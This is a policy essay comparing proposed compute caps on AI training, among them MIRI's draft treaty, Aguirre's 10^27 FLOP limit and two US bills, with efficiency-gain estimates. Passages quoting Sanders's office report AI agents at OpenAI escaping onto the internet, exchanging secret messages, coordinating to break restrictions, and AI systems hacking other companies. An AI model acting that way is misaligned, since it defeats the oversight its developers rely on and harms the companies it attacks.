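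*Taking control* would let only one institution, the Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC), train models above the cap. MAGIC would be a secure, isolated laboratory where scientists from all the member countries would study how to control advanced AI. Companies could train models between the two thresholds only if they gave a regulator positive evidence that the models were safe. Miotti admits that AI experts do not know how to produce such evidence. Until they do, a strict regulator would have to refuse every application, and the effective ban would begin at the Danger Threshold. If that threshold were 10^21 FLOP, as in the treaty, almost all language model training would stop.

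### Whether 10^25 is a ban

*How to Catch a GPU* lists 10^25 FLOP as a "strict" limit, which it defines as a prohibition. The figure comes from a single sentence in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025). That sentence says regulatory proposals often cite 10^25 FLOP as an initial ceiling, or 10^20 FLOP/s as a limit on cluster speed, and that crossing such a figure triggers "higher scrutiny". It therefore describes 10^25 FLOP as a threshold for closer examination in other people's proposals, not as a prohibition.

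The listing still has some basis. Al Ramiah and colleagues want a "Compute Pause Button" that would ban training any model beyond a critical amount of compute. One of their methods is offline licensing, in which a chip can perform a fixed number of operations and then stops until an authority renews its licence. Renewal could be automatic in normal times, and the authority could refuse it in an emergency. The paper doesn't specify the critical amount, so it contains no argument for a cap of 10^25. Raymond Koopmanschap co-wrote both this paper and the later one, so the later paper's table may record the level he and his colleagues had in mind.

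One argument for a cap of 10^25 would be convenience, since the EU's AI Act already requires the larger developers to calculate whether their models cross that line. According to MIRI's *Summary*, a short account of the draft agreement from 2026, GPT-4 was the first model above it. Strong open-weight models such as DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss-120B fall below it, so developers could keep making models of that kind. Some people would consider this the cap's main advantage, but MIRI would consider it a danger.

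### A ban on training that spares existing models

MIRI's ban on training above 10^24 FLOP would not apply to models trained before the agreement took effect. People could keep using Llama 3.1 or GPT-5, and could modify them within the limit on post-training.

Developers would need no permission for training runs below 10^22 FLOP. Scher and colleagues chose that threshold because models of this size have so far seemed harmless and because hobbyists would not cross it by accident. They calculate that 16 H100s would need about a week to reach it, which again assumes full rated speed. At 40 percent utilisation it would take 18 days.

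A developer would need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the training site for any run between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP, and either country's inspectors could refuse. The agreement's technical body could ask for copies of the model during training and order a pause if the model showed worrying abilities. A company in Texas would therefore need China's consent even for a training run that cost about $14,000 in chip rental.

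Exceptions could cover safety testing, self-driving vehicles, medical technology and other work that the head of the technical body considers safe, even above 10^24 FLOP. Two versions of the draft differ on who grants them. In the version by Scher and colleagues, the technical body grants exceptions, but any member of the Executive Council can veto them. The council would at first consist of the United States and China. The other version, *Article IV*, is on the If Anyone Builds It website, which accompanies a 2025 book that argues for a halt. This version requires a two-thirds vote of the council instead, so with two members, both must agree. In a larger council, a two-thirds majority could overrule a single objector, whereas the veto would let one country block every exception.

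The versions also differ on what happens if the inspecting agency does not answer. In the website version, a run between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP may go ahead after 30 days without an answer, although the agency can extend the deadline. In the version by Scher and colleagues, the developer must wait for an answer.

The agreement presumes that any unauthorised development beyond its limits aims at superintelligence, which it defines as AI able to plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. Member countries may respond with sanctions and, in an extreme case, what MIRI calls "narrow, targeted cyber and military operations". The same presumption would apply to a developer whose harmless chatbot took 1.1 × 10^24 FLOP to train. Because the consequences are so severe, the drafter needs a good reason for the level of the cap.

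### The argument from uncertainty

Scher and colleagues at MIRI expect models trained with 10^24 FLOP to be harmless with the algorithms of 2025. They chose that cap to leave a margin below the strongest models of the time. For comparison, training took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP for DeepSeek-R1 and about 5 × 10^24 for gpt-oss-120B.

The first reason to leave a margin below today's frontier is that nobody knows how much compute a dangerous system needs. Scaling laws forecast only a model's error in predicting text. As MIRI explains, predicting danger would also require showing that this error tracks scores on some test, and that those scores track what the model can do in the world. Scaling laws also assume that algorithms and data stay the same, but both are improving fast.

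The next step is that the two possible mistakes have very different costs. If the cap is too low, the world loses a great deal of useful AI, as MIRI accepts. If the cap is too high, somebody may train a system that nobody can contain. MIRI does not write this as a formula, but the reasoning amounts to saying that a higher cap is worthwhile only if

G > p × L

G is the value of the additional models that the higher cap allows. L is the loss if one of them is catastrophic, and p is the probability that the dangerous level of compute lies between the old cap and the new one. If L is ten thousand times G, the higher cap is worthwhile only when p is below one in ten thousand, and no existing forecasting method could establish that p is that low.

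The argument depends on how large L is and whether p is above zero. Scher and colleagues take human extinction as the loss and say that many experts put its probability at around 10 percent. They cite a 2023 survey in which 38 percent of respondents from leading AI conferences gave at least a 10 percent chance of an extremely bad outcome from AI that outperforms people at everything, though most respondents gave a lower figure. A drafter who thinks the worst case is a serious but recoverable accident could accept the same logic and choose a much higher cap.

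MIRI illustrates its conclusion by saying that a driver in fog who knows there is a cliff somewhere ahead should brake hard. Scher and colleagues add that waiting for clearer signs would give chips more time to spread and governments more time to build secret facilities.

### Larger runs have already happened

Grok 4, the largest known training run when MIRI published its agreement, used 500 times as much compute as the agreement's cap of 10^24 FLOP would allow. Neither Grok 4 nor the dozens of other models above the cap caused a catastrophe. This is evidence that the probability of a run in this range causing one is very small, at least with the algorithms of 2025. The argument from uncertainty would then justify a cap near the frontier, beyond which there is no experience to draw on, but not one far below it. MIRI compares its proposal to braking a car, but braking would only keep training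 runs from growing, while a cap of 10^24 would require them to be much smaller than they are now.

MIRI's main reply is that algorithms will keep improving. It expected the agreement to take effect one or two years after publication, and cited an estimate that the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a run of 10^24 FLOP in November 2027 would match one of 9 × 10^24 FLOP in November 2025, which is more than either DeepSeek-R1 or gpt-oss-120B used. The cap might therefore allow models as good as those by the time it took effect.

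How long the margin would last depends on the rate of improvement. A MIRI post from December 2025, a month after the agreement, argued that the compute needed to catch up with existing capabilities might be falling 60-fold a year. The table shows, for each rate, how long after Grok 4's release in July 2025 a run at the cap could first match it.

| Cap | Margin below Grok 4 | Time to match it at 3× a year | Time to match it at 60× a year |
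|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 FLOP | 500-fold | 5.7 years | 1.5 years |
| 10^25 FLOP | 50-fold | 3.6 years | 1 year |

At the slower rate, a cap of 10^24 leaves time to negotiate an agreement and bring it into force. At the faster rate, a developer could match Grok 4 within that cap by early 2027, and could do so even earlier within a cap of 10^25. The agreement's restrictions on research would slow this progress only once they took effect. The reply is therefore a good argument against a cap at the frontier, but it also makes MIRI's own cap look less cautious.

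MIRI also answers that the absence of disasters so far proves little about what existing models can do. Tests often fail to bring out a model's full abilities, and they are weak evidence of what happens when many AI systems interact. Miotti similarly argues that people regularly discover new capabilities in AI systems long after millions of users have gained access to the systems. This is true, but the argument weakens with time, because each further year of heavy use without disaster makes a hidden catastrophic ability less likely, unless somebody finds a new way to use the model.

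The opposite complaint is that a cap of 10^24 may still be too high. If nobody knows where the danger begins, it could begin at 10^23, and the argument from uncertainty provides no lower limit for the cap. MIRI concedes that it is betting that 10^24 FLOP is not enough to build superintelligence with the methods that exist before the agreement, and that 10^22 FLOP will not be enough even with methods developed illegally afterwards. A commenter on MIRI's post thought that 10^20 FLOP, which a single H100 at full speed can perform in 28 hours, might be enough to build superintelligence, and concluded that a plan should not depend on enforcing a limit that low.

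The cap stays above zero because of evidence about smaller models and the value of the work they do. Critics use the same kind of evidence about larger models. MIRI treats the good record of models at 10^22 FLOP as a reason to leave them unmonitored, so it cannot entirely dismiss the good record of models at 10^25. Any reason to treat the two differently has to come from the size of the margin, which depends more on algorithms than on uncertainty in general.

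### The work that a low cap would stop

A cap of 10^24 would affect few developers but many users. The 50 to 100 models above that cap by mid-2025 were a tiny share of all models but included most of the leading general-purpose assistants. Under MIRI's agreement, these assistants would stay in use but have no stronger successors. If the agreement had taken effect on the day MIRI published it, OpenAI could not have trained GPT-6 Astra.

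Scher and colleagues at MIRI acknowledge that the world would forgo benefits from AI, that industry and financial markets would bear costs, and that the United States would lose its lead in AI, but they consider these losses better than a race to superintelligence. Their draft reduces the losses by exempting existing models and allowing other exceptions. Miotti adds that most AI research with concrete applications, such as cancer detection, does not depend on ever larger models.

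The exceptions suit specialised systems best. A developer of X-ray-reading software could describe the model's purpose and show that it does little else. A general model that helps doctors, programmers and chemists is harder to fit into a list of safe activities, because its usefulness comes from the same breadth that MIRI fears. Such models probably account for most of the value lost under the caps, and no exception in the draft would recover it.

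MIRI's cap would also forbid many models that MIRI expects to be safe. Some supporters of a halt want no model to exceed today's best, for example because they fear job losses. MIRI aims only to prevent superintelligence and other unacceptably dangerous AI, which it hopes would require more capability than the best existing model has. It accepts the broader ban as a precaution because it cannot say how far above the frontier the danger lies.

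### No regulator has gone this low

MIRI's cap is a tenth of the EU's threshold and a hundredth of California's, neither of which is a ban. A commenter on MIRI's post warned that officials would see the proposal as far outside the range of acceptable policy, because current rules do not even treat models trained with that much compute as frontier models. The commenter suspected that legislators had chosen their numbers for political feasibility rather than safety. One of the post's writers at MIRI agreed that the post could help here, because it had concentrated on the safety analysis.

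That answers the objection that 10^24 is arbitrary. Another objection is that governments will never accept such a cap. Scher and colleagues concede that the political will does not exist, and propose building up to the agreement in stages, starting with transparency measures between the United States and China. Miotti points to American polling from 2023 in which 82 percent of respondents preferred to slow AI down and 8 percent to speed it up. Such polls show sympathy for slowing AI, but voters might not support a ban at 10^24 once they knew which products it would prevent.

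Arms control offers better support. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 required the main naval powers to scrap dozens of capital ships, and the START treaty of 1991 required the United States and the Soviet Union to phase out more than four thousand nuclear warheads. Both set limits below what the parties already had, whereas MIRI's agreement would let everyone keep their existing models. But START took nine years of intermittent negotiation, and the margin in a cap of 10^24 would not last that long even at the slower rate of algorithmic progress in the table. A cap that is suitable when negotiations start may therefore be much too high by the time they finish.

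### Whether frontier models are still harmless

MIRI's argument in November 2025 relied on a judgement that frontier models were not yet "dangerous in the relevant sense". MIRI was thinking of superintelligence and of AI that could automate AI research. It also noted that companies could no longer rule out that their models would substantially help novices develop biological or chemical weapons. A government that mainly feared an engineered pandemic would therefore have had reason to doubt the judgement from the start.

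The evidence has changed most on automated AI research. MIRI wrote that AI systems might plausibly do frontier research by themselves within a couple of years. Clark (2026), a co-founder of Anthropic, tracks progress on PostTrainBench in the newsletter *Import AI 468*. The benchmark tests how much an AI system can improve an open-weight model. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 9.9 percent in September 2025, and Claude Opus 4.6 scored 23.2 percent in March 2026. By August, Locus, Intology's system built on Claude Opus 5, had reached 44.7 percent. With more compute, Locus produced models that together outperformed the official, human-tuned version of Qwen3-1.7B.

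The result shows AI doing better than professional engineers at a real task in AI development, less than a year after MIRI treated this as a future possibility. It does not show that an AI system could design and train a successor to GPT-6 Astra, because Qwen3-1.7B is a very small model and tuning it is only one part of AI research. Clark also reports that about 1,337 employees of leading AI companies, including chief scientists and co-founders, asked the US government to support an international effort on tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development.

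No AI system so far meets the definition of superintelligence in MIRI's agreement or has caused a catastrophe on the scale that the agreement is meant to prevent. But AI systems now partly have the ability that MIRI singled out as a threat to its research restrictions. A drafter in December 2026 can't simply assume that the strongest models are harmless and treat everything below them as a safety margin.

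If frontier models have become dangerous, the case for a low cap is stronger, because critics could no longer argue that larger runs have been harmless, and the safety margin could be measured from a known amount of compute. GPT-6 Astra used about 900 times as much compute as a cap of 10^24 FLOP would allow. A run at that cap would match it after about six years if the compute needed for the same capabilities fell threefold a year, and after about 20 months if it fell 60-fold a year.

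The weak point would then be that MIRI's draft lets people keep using existing models. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that once someone has trained a system that could cause a catastrophe or substantially automate AI development, governments must control its use as well, which would require more invasive measures than the draft contains. Miotti's ban on possession would cover such systems. The ban is unworkable for open-weight models that people have already copied, but the models trained with the most compute run on their developers' own servers, where an inspector could check whether the company had switched them off.

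## Caps of 10^26 and 10^27, at or near the frontier

In March 2023, the Future of Life Institute published an open letter that called on all AI labs to stop training systems "more powerful than GPT-4" for at least six months. This was a temporary cap at what was then the frontier, but the letter did not specify a compute threshold. It also called on governments to impose a moratorium if the labs could not arrange a pause quickly. *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act Section by Section* (2026), which explains a bill to ban the construction of new AI data centres, quotes the passage at length.

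Nobody outside OpenAI could have applied the limit in 2023, because OpenAI had not disclosed GPT-4's training compute and a rival planning a large run had no figure to compare it with. If "more powerful" than GPT-4 referred to capability, the rival would have had to train the model to find out whether the pause covered it.

The implied compute line was about 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP, Epoch AI's later estimate for GPT-4. With frontier training compute growing about fivefold a year, a six-month pause would have delayed slightly more than one doubling of the leading labs' training compute. The labs did not pause, and GPT-6 Astra took about 43 times as much compute as GPT-4. A line based on capability would also cover some models trained with less compute than GPT-4, such as DeepSeek-R1, which took about a fifth as much but is much better at mathematics.

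### Aguirre's ban at 10^27

Aguirre, a co-founder of the institute behind the letter, proposed exact figures in 2025. In "How to not build AGI", a chapter of his essay *Keep the Future Human*, he asks countries that host AI systems to cap them at 10^27 FLOP in total and 10^20 FLOP/s while running. Developers would also have to report the compute and speed of any model above 10^25 FLOP or 10^18 FLOP/s.

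Aguirre separates AI that governments must prohibit from AI that they must manage, and he mainly wants to prohibit a runaway to superintelligence. Rival countries would have to check each other's compliance, so he wants the rule to be as unambiguous as possible, and a count of FLOP is less ambiguous than any description of what a system can do. Verification would need the cooperation of only a handful of large companies, because ASML alone makes the machines that etch AI chips, TSMC manufactures most of the chips, and a few firms such as Nvidia design them. Aguirre also opposes building a system first and judging its safety afterwards, because a developer that has spent heavily on a model will want to use it, and others will want to steal it.

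None of these reasons explains the choice of 10^27 in particular. Keep the Future Human justifies the figure only by saying that it exceeded the compute used to train any system at the time, and adds that a larger or smaller number might prove justified. The largest known training runs of 2025, for Grok-3 and Grok 4, each used about half that amount, so the cap left room for about one more doubling.

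Aguirre concedes that a compute limit, "unless it is quite low", probably would not prevent artificial general intelligence (AGI) powerful enough to disrupt civilisation. By AGI he means AI that combines high capability, autonomy and generality. Keep the Future Human also proposes that developers of such systems need government approval of a safety plan before training, and that they be liable for any harm the systems do, even without proof of fault. Executives could face criminal penalties in the worst cases. Small models would be exempt from this strict liability, but the threshold for "small" would be at least ten times lower than the caps, at 10^26 FLOP or less.

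Under the plan, the US government would first ask every company that is based in the United States, does business there or uses American-made chips to stop any new training run that might exceed 10^27 FLOP. It would urge other countries to do the same and warn them that it might lift its own pause if they refused. Within about a year, developers would have to register runs above 10^25 FLOP, and owners of clusters faster than 10^18 FLOP/s would need regular permission from a remote authority to keep computing. An international agreement would follow.

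A cluster of 10^18 FLOP/s contains about 1,000 H100s. Aguirre equates this with about 100 of Nvidia's newer B200 chips. In 16-bit arithmetic, 100 B200s match only about 250 H100s, so the comparison works only if the B200s use shorter numbers. Developers often use them when running a finished model, so the choice of number format affects a speed limit even more than it affects a training cap.

### What a speed limit adds

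A training cap does nothing about extra inference compute, or about an owner who connects thousands of copies of a model. Aguirre's second limit applies to the running system:

speed = compute used for the next output ÷ time since the previous output

The limit of 10^20 FLOP/s is generous, equal to the rated speed of 100,000 H100s. A model with 500 billion active parameters needs about 10^12 FLOP to generate one token, so a system at the limit could generate 100 million tokens a second, roughly as many words as 30 million people talking at once.

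Under the full definition, the limit would not affect an ordinary chatbot, even one with hundreds of millions of users. Only computation that could have changed an output counts toward that output, and one user's conversation does not influence another's, so each conversation is far below the limit. Keep the Future Human also suggests a shortcut, measuring the speed of the whole cluster that runs the model. A popular chatbot may well keep more than 100,000 H100s busy and would exceed the limit by that measure.

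Aguirre's definition would, however, treat agents that work together as one system, because each one's output depends on messages from the others. According to the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders' *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, more than 1,000 AI agents at OpenAI found their own way onto the internet in July 2026, sent one another tens of thousands of secret messages and coordinated to break the company's restrictions. OpenAI took nearly two weeks to notice. If each agent wrote 100 tokens a second with a model of 500 billion active parameters, the group would run at 10^17 FLOP/s, a thousandth of the limit. The limit would stop only groups of more than a million such agents.

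A speed limit is also easier for inspectors to check. To check a total, they need records of everything a cluster has done over several months, but they can calculate its maximum speed immediately from the number and type of its chips. Aguirre suggests enforcing the limit through the chips themselves, by giving each chip a list of the other chips it may communicate with.

Aguirre's example of how governments might introduce the plan applies the 10^27 FLOP limit to training, but his main proposal applies it to all the compute behind any single output, including the compute used to train and run every model involved. GPT-6 Astra's training took about 9 × 10^26 FLOP, which would leave 10^26 for running it. At the maximum permitted speed, a system of GPT-6 Astra agents would use this up in about 12 days unless a person significantly changed its input, which would restart the count for running.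 If GPT-6 Astra used an answer from Grok 4, the combined total would be 1.4 × 10^27 FLOP, and the result would be illegal even though each model complies by itself. This version of the rule would be hard to apply to everyday software, which often combines models from several companies.

### Control AI's version

*A Narrow Path*, the Control AI plan that Miotti co-wrote, has the same ban above 10^27 FLOP. According to the comparison in *How to Catch a GPU*, the plan also includes a speed limit of 10^19 FLOP/s and licences from 10^25 FLOP. A licence is a stronger requirement than Aguirre's registration because the authority can refuse to grant one.

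The lower speed limit, which corresponds to 10,000 H100s, could matter more than anything else in the plan if it covers clusters used for training. A developer at 40 percent utilisation would then need almost eight years to reach 10^27 FLOP and could reach only about 1.3 × 10^26 in a year, so the real cap on training would be closer to 10^26. With Aguirre's speed limit applied in the same way, a run of 10^27 FLOP would be possible but would take about 290 days.

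*A Narrow Path* is also more centralised. *Keep the Future Human* describes it as routing all frontier development through a single international body, much like the laboratory in Miotti's earlier proposals. Aguirre endorses the plan but expects it to need even more political will and coordination than his own.

### Two bills in the US Congress

The *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (S. 2938), a U.S. Senate bill from Republican Josh Hawley and Democrat Richard Blumenthal, defines an advanced AI system as one trained with more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations. Including integer operations matters because chips can do some AI calculations with whole numbers, which a count of floating-point operations would miss.

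The bill covers a developer as soon as it takes steps to start a training run of that size. The developer must then join a testing programme at the Department of Energy and hand over whatever the department needs for the tests, which can include the model's code, training data and parameters. A developer that fails to do so may not release the model, and the fine is at least $1 million a day.

S. 2938 does not forbid any training run or set a standard that models must pass. A developer could take part, receive a report describing serious dangers and release the model anyway. The bill also defines deployment as giving access to people outside the company, so the developer could use the model internally without restriction. The minimum fine comes to $365 million over a year, less than a third of the roughly $1.25 billion it would cost to rent the chips to train GPT-6 Astra at $2 per chip-hour.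 For someone drafting a cap, the bill would be useful mainly as a source of evidence, since the department would have to send Congress a detailed plan for federal oversight within 360 days and update it every year.

The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September 2026, is much stricter. It would permanently ban superintelligence and temporarily pause the development of "advanced AI." According to Stan (2026), in *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*, the bill's section-by-section summary defines advanced AI as systems trained with 10^25 or more operations. The pause would therefore apply to systems trained with as little as half of GPT-4's training compute, which is a tenth of the threshold in S. 2938. The shorter summary by Sanders and Casar, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*,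 gives no compute figure.

The pause would start at once and end when a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had set clear rules. It would have no fixed length, and while it lasted, the bill would work as a cap of 10^25 FLOP. Afterwards, companies that build or sell advanced AI would need a charter from the department. They would also have to submit plans before development and get approval before public release, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026).

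The permanent ban applies regardless of compute. It covers systems that exceed human ability in most tasks or could plan and carry out the overthrow of humanity. It also covers any system with one of six "precursor" characteristics, such as the ability to deceive people, to help design biological weapons, or to automate or greatly accelerate AI research. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) objects that existing models already qualify. The sponsors' press release described today's models as able to hack into computers and automate research, and the bill forbids possessing, funding or internally using a system with such a trait. If existing models do qualify, the bill would apply to models now in use, as Miotti's ban on possession would.

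The penalties include up to 20 years in prison, and Reason notes that they apply to reckless as well as deliberate violations. A researcher could in principle commit a crime by training a small model that turned out to have a forbidden trait. A ban that counted only FLOP would avoid that risk, but the sponsors fear the trait itself, and such a ban would allow a small model that could design a pandemic virus.

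Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, writes that the bill is unlikely to pass the Republican-controlled Congress, although several employees of leading AI companies endorsed it. Both bills will lapse unless Congress passes them before its term ends in January 2027. For the next Congress, Casar has suggested a "skinny bill" against recursive self-improvement, in which AI designs and builds better AI. As he describes it, the bill would restrict that activity rather than set a size limit.

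The companies' own promises to stop also don't refer to compute. Sanders's office quotes Meta and OpenAI as saying in 2025 that they would stop development if a system became too dangerous to operate safely, and Anthropic as saying in 2023 that it would pause scaling if its models outpaced its safeguards. Each company decides when its condition is met, and that judgment is harder to dispute or verify than a number.

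### What each line would have stopped

| Line (FLOP) | Proposal | Effect above the line | Models above it | GPT-6 Astra's position |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^25 | Sanders–Casar bill | Pause until a new department sets rules | At least 33 by mid-2025 | 90 times the line |
| 2.1 × 10^25 | 2023 open letter | Six-month pause | Includes Llama 3.1 405B, GPT-4.5, Claude Opus 4, Grok-3, Grok 4 | 43 times the line |
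| 10^26 | S. 2938 | Compulsory testing, no ban | Includes Grok-3, Grok 4 and perhaps Claude Opus 4 | 9 times the line |
| 10^27 | Aguirre; *A Narrow Path* | Ban | None publicly known | About 10 percent below |

No prominent proposal would ban training at 10^26 FLOP, although that threshold has already appeared in American law. Such a ban would have allowed GPT-4.5 and GPT-5 but prevented both recent Grok models and GPT-6 Astra.

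A cap of 10^27 would have stopped none of the models with public estimates, but it would affect OpenAI immediately. GPT-6 Astra's estimated training compute is 10 percent below the cap, a gap equal to about a month's growth at a rate of threefold to fivefold a year. OpenAI could replace it with a model that used about the same amount of compute, but not with one that used twice as much.

Even that small margin exists only if the newspaper figure includes all the compute that counts toward the cap. Aguirre's rules would also count the compute behind any models that wrote some of the training data. An additional 10^26 FLOP, less than Epoch AI's estimate for Claude Opus 4 alone, would put GPT-6 Astra over the cap. The rules forbid running a model above the cap as well as training one, so OpenAI would have to withdraw GPT-6 Astra.

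Other developers would have far more room under a cap of 10^27. Meta could train a successor to Llama 3.1 405B with 26 times as much compute, and DeepSeek could train a successor to DeepSeek-V3 with 300 times as much. The cap would hold back the leader while everyone else caught up. It would also allow a company to train a model as large as GPT-6 Astra and publish the parameters. To prevent this, Aguirre would rely on his safety rules, which make no exception for open-weight models and assume that users will remove any safeguard they can.

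### The case for a cap at the frontier

A cap at the frontier would take away almost nothing that people already have. The assistants they use today would stay legal, and companies could keep improving them within the limit. Society would lose the value of larger future models, but that value is uncertain and few voters defend it.

Violations of a cap this high are also easier to spot than violations of a lower one. Very few organisations own enough chips for a run of 10^27 FLOP, and operating that many chips takes large buildings and a great deal of electricity. Many more organisations could carry out a run of 10^24 FLOP quietly.

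The absence of catastrophes so far is evidence against setting a cap below the frontier and supports setting one at the frontier. A drafter who trusts that record would let developers use as much compute in a training run as they already have, but no more. Aguirre's cap had roughly this effect when he chose it.

Political support may also be easier to find. Roll Call reported that Brendan Steinhauser, who heads the Alliance for Secure AI, praised Sanders and Casar for confronting superintelligence but did not endorse their ban and called for "a more measured approach". Groups like his might accept a limit that left existing products alone. Casar acknowledged that some people, including some in the tech industry, object to a compulsory American pause without an international agreement. Aguirre's offer to lift the American pause if other countries refuse to join would partly answer that objection,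 but it would also give those countries an easy way to end the pause.

### The case against

All of this assumes that frontier models are safe enough to keep making. The incidents that Sanders's office lists are evidence against this. Besides the OpenAI agents, the office says OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta have all acknowledged cases in which their AI escaped human control and hacked into other companies' systems. The office is arguing for a ban, and none of these incidents was a catastrophe. But every model with a public compute estimate is below 10^27 FLOP, and if the models involved were too, a 10^27 cap would have allowed all of them.

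Automated research is a more direct problem for Aguirre, because his cap is meant to prevent a runaway. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, and attributed most of the acceleration to the use of AI in research and development, according to Reason. This process does not need larger training runs. AI systems could find better algorithms, use them to train a stronger model within the cap, and then use that model to find the next improvement. If the compute needed for a given capability fell threefold a year, a run of 10^27 FLOP in December 2027 would match one of 3 × 10^27 today. The speed limit would slow the research only if a single connected system used more than 100,000 H100s.

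A cap at the frontier therefore has no safety margin when it takes effect, and the capability it permits keeps growing afterwards. A cap of 10^26 FLOP would do somewhat better, because GPT-6 Astra used nine times that amount. Developers under the cap would need about two years to match it if training efficiency improved threefold a year, or a little over six months if it improved 60-fold a year. But this cap would be harder to pass, because at least three existing models could not legally have a successor of the same size.

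How much the missing margin matters depends on what else is in the law. Aguirre combines his cap with licences, liability and safety cases (evidence-based arguments that a system is safe), so a dangerous model below 10^27 FLOP would still need a regulator's approval. With those rules in force, 10^27 is a reasonable backstop against a sudden jump in scale. A government that adopted only the cap would let every developer build as many models of GPT-6 Astra's size as it could afford.

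The case for a cap of 10^27 FLOP has also weakened over time. In 2025, the cap was twice the compute of the largest known training run and would have disrupted nobody. By December 2026, it was only about 1.1 times the largest known run, and an undisclosed model may already exceed it. Once a company releases such a model, a government that wants to adopt the cap will have to either take the model away from its users or exempt it. An exemption would let the first company to exceed the cap keep a model that its competitors could not legally match in training compute.

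## Measuring how fast algorithms reduce the compute needed

The safety margin under any cap shrinks as developers find ways to train equally capable models with less compute. Let g be the factor by which the compute needed for a given capability falls each year. After t years, a capability that once took C₀ takes

C = C₀ / g^t

If g is 3, a model that takes 9 × 10^25 FLOP to train today will take 3 × 10^25 in a year and 10^25 in two years. Many studies report a halving time instead. A halving time of T months corresponds to g = 2^(12/T), so 12 months gives g = 2 and three months gives g = 16.

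Published estimates of g run from about 2 to about 60. Much of the disagreement comes from measuring different things.

### From a scaling curve to a yearly rate

Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* explains efficiency gains with a graph of capability against training compute. For a given set of algorithms, the line rises as compute increases. A new technique, such as better filtering of the training data, shifts the whole line left because each level of capability takes less compute. The size of the shift is the efficiency gain, and g is the shift over one year.

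Ideally, researchers would train models of many sizes with each year's methods and compare the lines. That would cost far too much at frontier scale, so most studies use models that developers have already released. The crudest estimate compares only two models. GPT-4, released in March 2023, took about 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP to train, and DeepSeek-R1, released in January 2025, took about 4 × 10^24. That is a 5.3-fold reduction in 22 months, or a g of about 2.5. But DeepSeek-R1 is much better than GPT-4 at mathematics, so merely matching GPT-4 in that subject would have taken even less compute, and the true g for mathematics must be higher. For some other skill it might be lower. Larger studies try to average out such differences.

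### The historical baseline of about threefold a year

Most policy papers cite the estimate by Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) in *Algorithmic progress in language models*. Ho and colleagues collected more than 400 language models tested on Wikipedia articles or on the Penn Treebank, an older collection of mostly newspaper text. About 231 of the models, from 2012 to 2023, had all the information needed for the analysis. They measured performance by loss, which is lower when a model predicts each next token better. Researchers often convert loss to perplexity, which is e raised to the power of the loss. A perplexity of 10 means that the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among ten equally likely tokens.

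Ho and colleagues started from a standard scaling law, in which loss depends on the number of parameters N and the number of training tokens D:

L = E + A / N^α + B / D^β

E is the loss that would remain however large the model, and the other constants come from fitting the equation to data. To add progress over time, they assumed that better algorithms act like extra parameters and extra data:

effective N = N × e^(a × t) and effective D = D × e^(b × t)

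Since training compute is about 6 × N × D, effective compute grows by a factor of g = e^(a + b) each year even if the real N and D stay the same. The values of a, b and the other constants come from a single fit to the losses of all the models.

Ho and colleagues compared about 90 versions of the equation by how well each predicted models left out of the fit. Their preferred version gives a halving time of 8.4 months, or a g of 2.7. The 95 percent confidence interval is 4.5 to 14.3 months, which corresponds to a g between 1.8 and 6.3. Over five years, the lowest g in that range reduces the compute needed 18-fold and the highest about 10,000-fold. When they pooled their ten best versions, the median halving time was 7.8 months, close to the "threefold a year" that others quote, but the interval widened to between 1.5 and 17.6 months.

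The rate is hard to estimate, partly because developers tended to adopt new algorithms and increase compute at the same time, so a statistical model can easily attribute the effect of one to the other. The method also cannot distinguish better training data from better use of the same data. That matters less for a cap than for the history of the field, because a cap on FLOP allows both kinds of gain. A more serious gap for anyone drafting a cap is that the study omits fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and every other improvement made after pre-training.

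Extrapolating the rate from 2014 to 2023 gives a total gain of about 22,000-fold. Ho and colleagues did not observe a gain of even half that size anywhere in their data, and they found no compelling evidence that modern methods would let an extremely small model match a much larger one.

### Gains that shrink in small runs

In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) ran experiments to try to account for the 22,000-fold gain. They took a small modern language model, undid its improvements one at a time and measured how much extra compute it needed to reach the same loss. Most of the improvements saved less than half the compute. Together, the changes they tested gave less than a tenfold gain, and techniques they knew only from other papers contributed a further factor of less than ten. At small scale, they could therefore account for less than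 a 100-fold gain.

They also found that the gains from separate improvements overlap. Multiplying those gains predicted a 21.7-fold increase in efficiency over an older design, but a model that combined all the improvements was only 7.9 times as efficient. An estimate of g that multiplies the gains claimed in individual papers will therefore be too high.

Most of the rest seems to come from techniques that help more as models grow. The largest is the Transformer, the 2017 design behind today's leading language models, which replaced an earlier design called the LSTM. In the experiments, the Transformer's advantage was 7.9-fold at an easy loss target and 29-fold at a harder one. Gundlach and colleagues extended the trend to 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, their figure for a typical notable model of 2023, and estimated a 352-fold advantage. A better balance between model size and training data added 3.7-fold,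 and everything else they counted added 2.6-fold:

352 × 3.7 × 2.6 ≈ 3,400

The paper's own total, before rounding, is 3,360-fold between 2012 and 2023, or a g of 2.1. This is a long extrapolation, since the largest model in these experiments had 29 million parameters, and a small error in the LSTM's scaling trend would change the result a good deal.

If Gundlach and colleagues are right, g has no single value even for one group of models. They consider a series of mixture-of-experts Transformers, each trained with more compute than the last. The series becomes about 63 percent more efficient each year relative to LSTMs, but it stays twice as efficient as ordinary Transformers throughout, so its yearly improvement over them is zero. The models all use the same algorithms, so the apparent progress comes from making them bigger. A cap would end that source of progress for anyone already at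 the limit.

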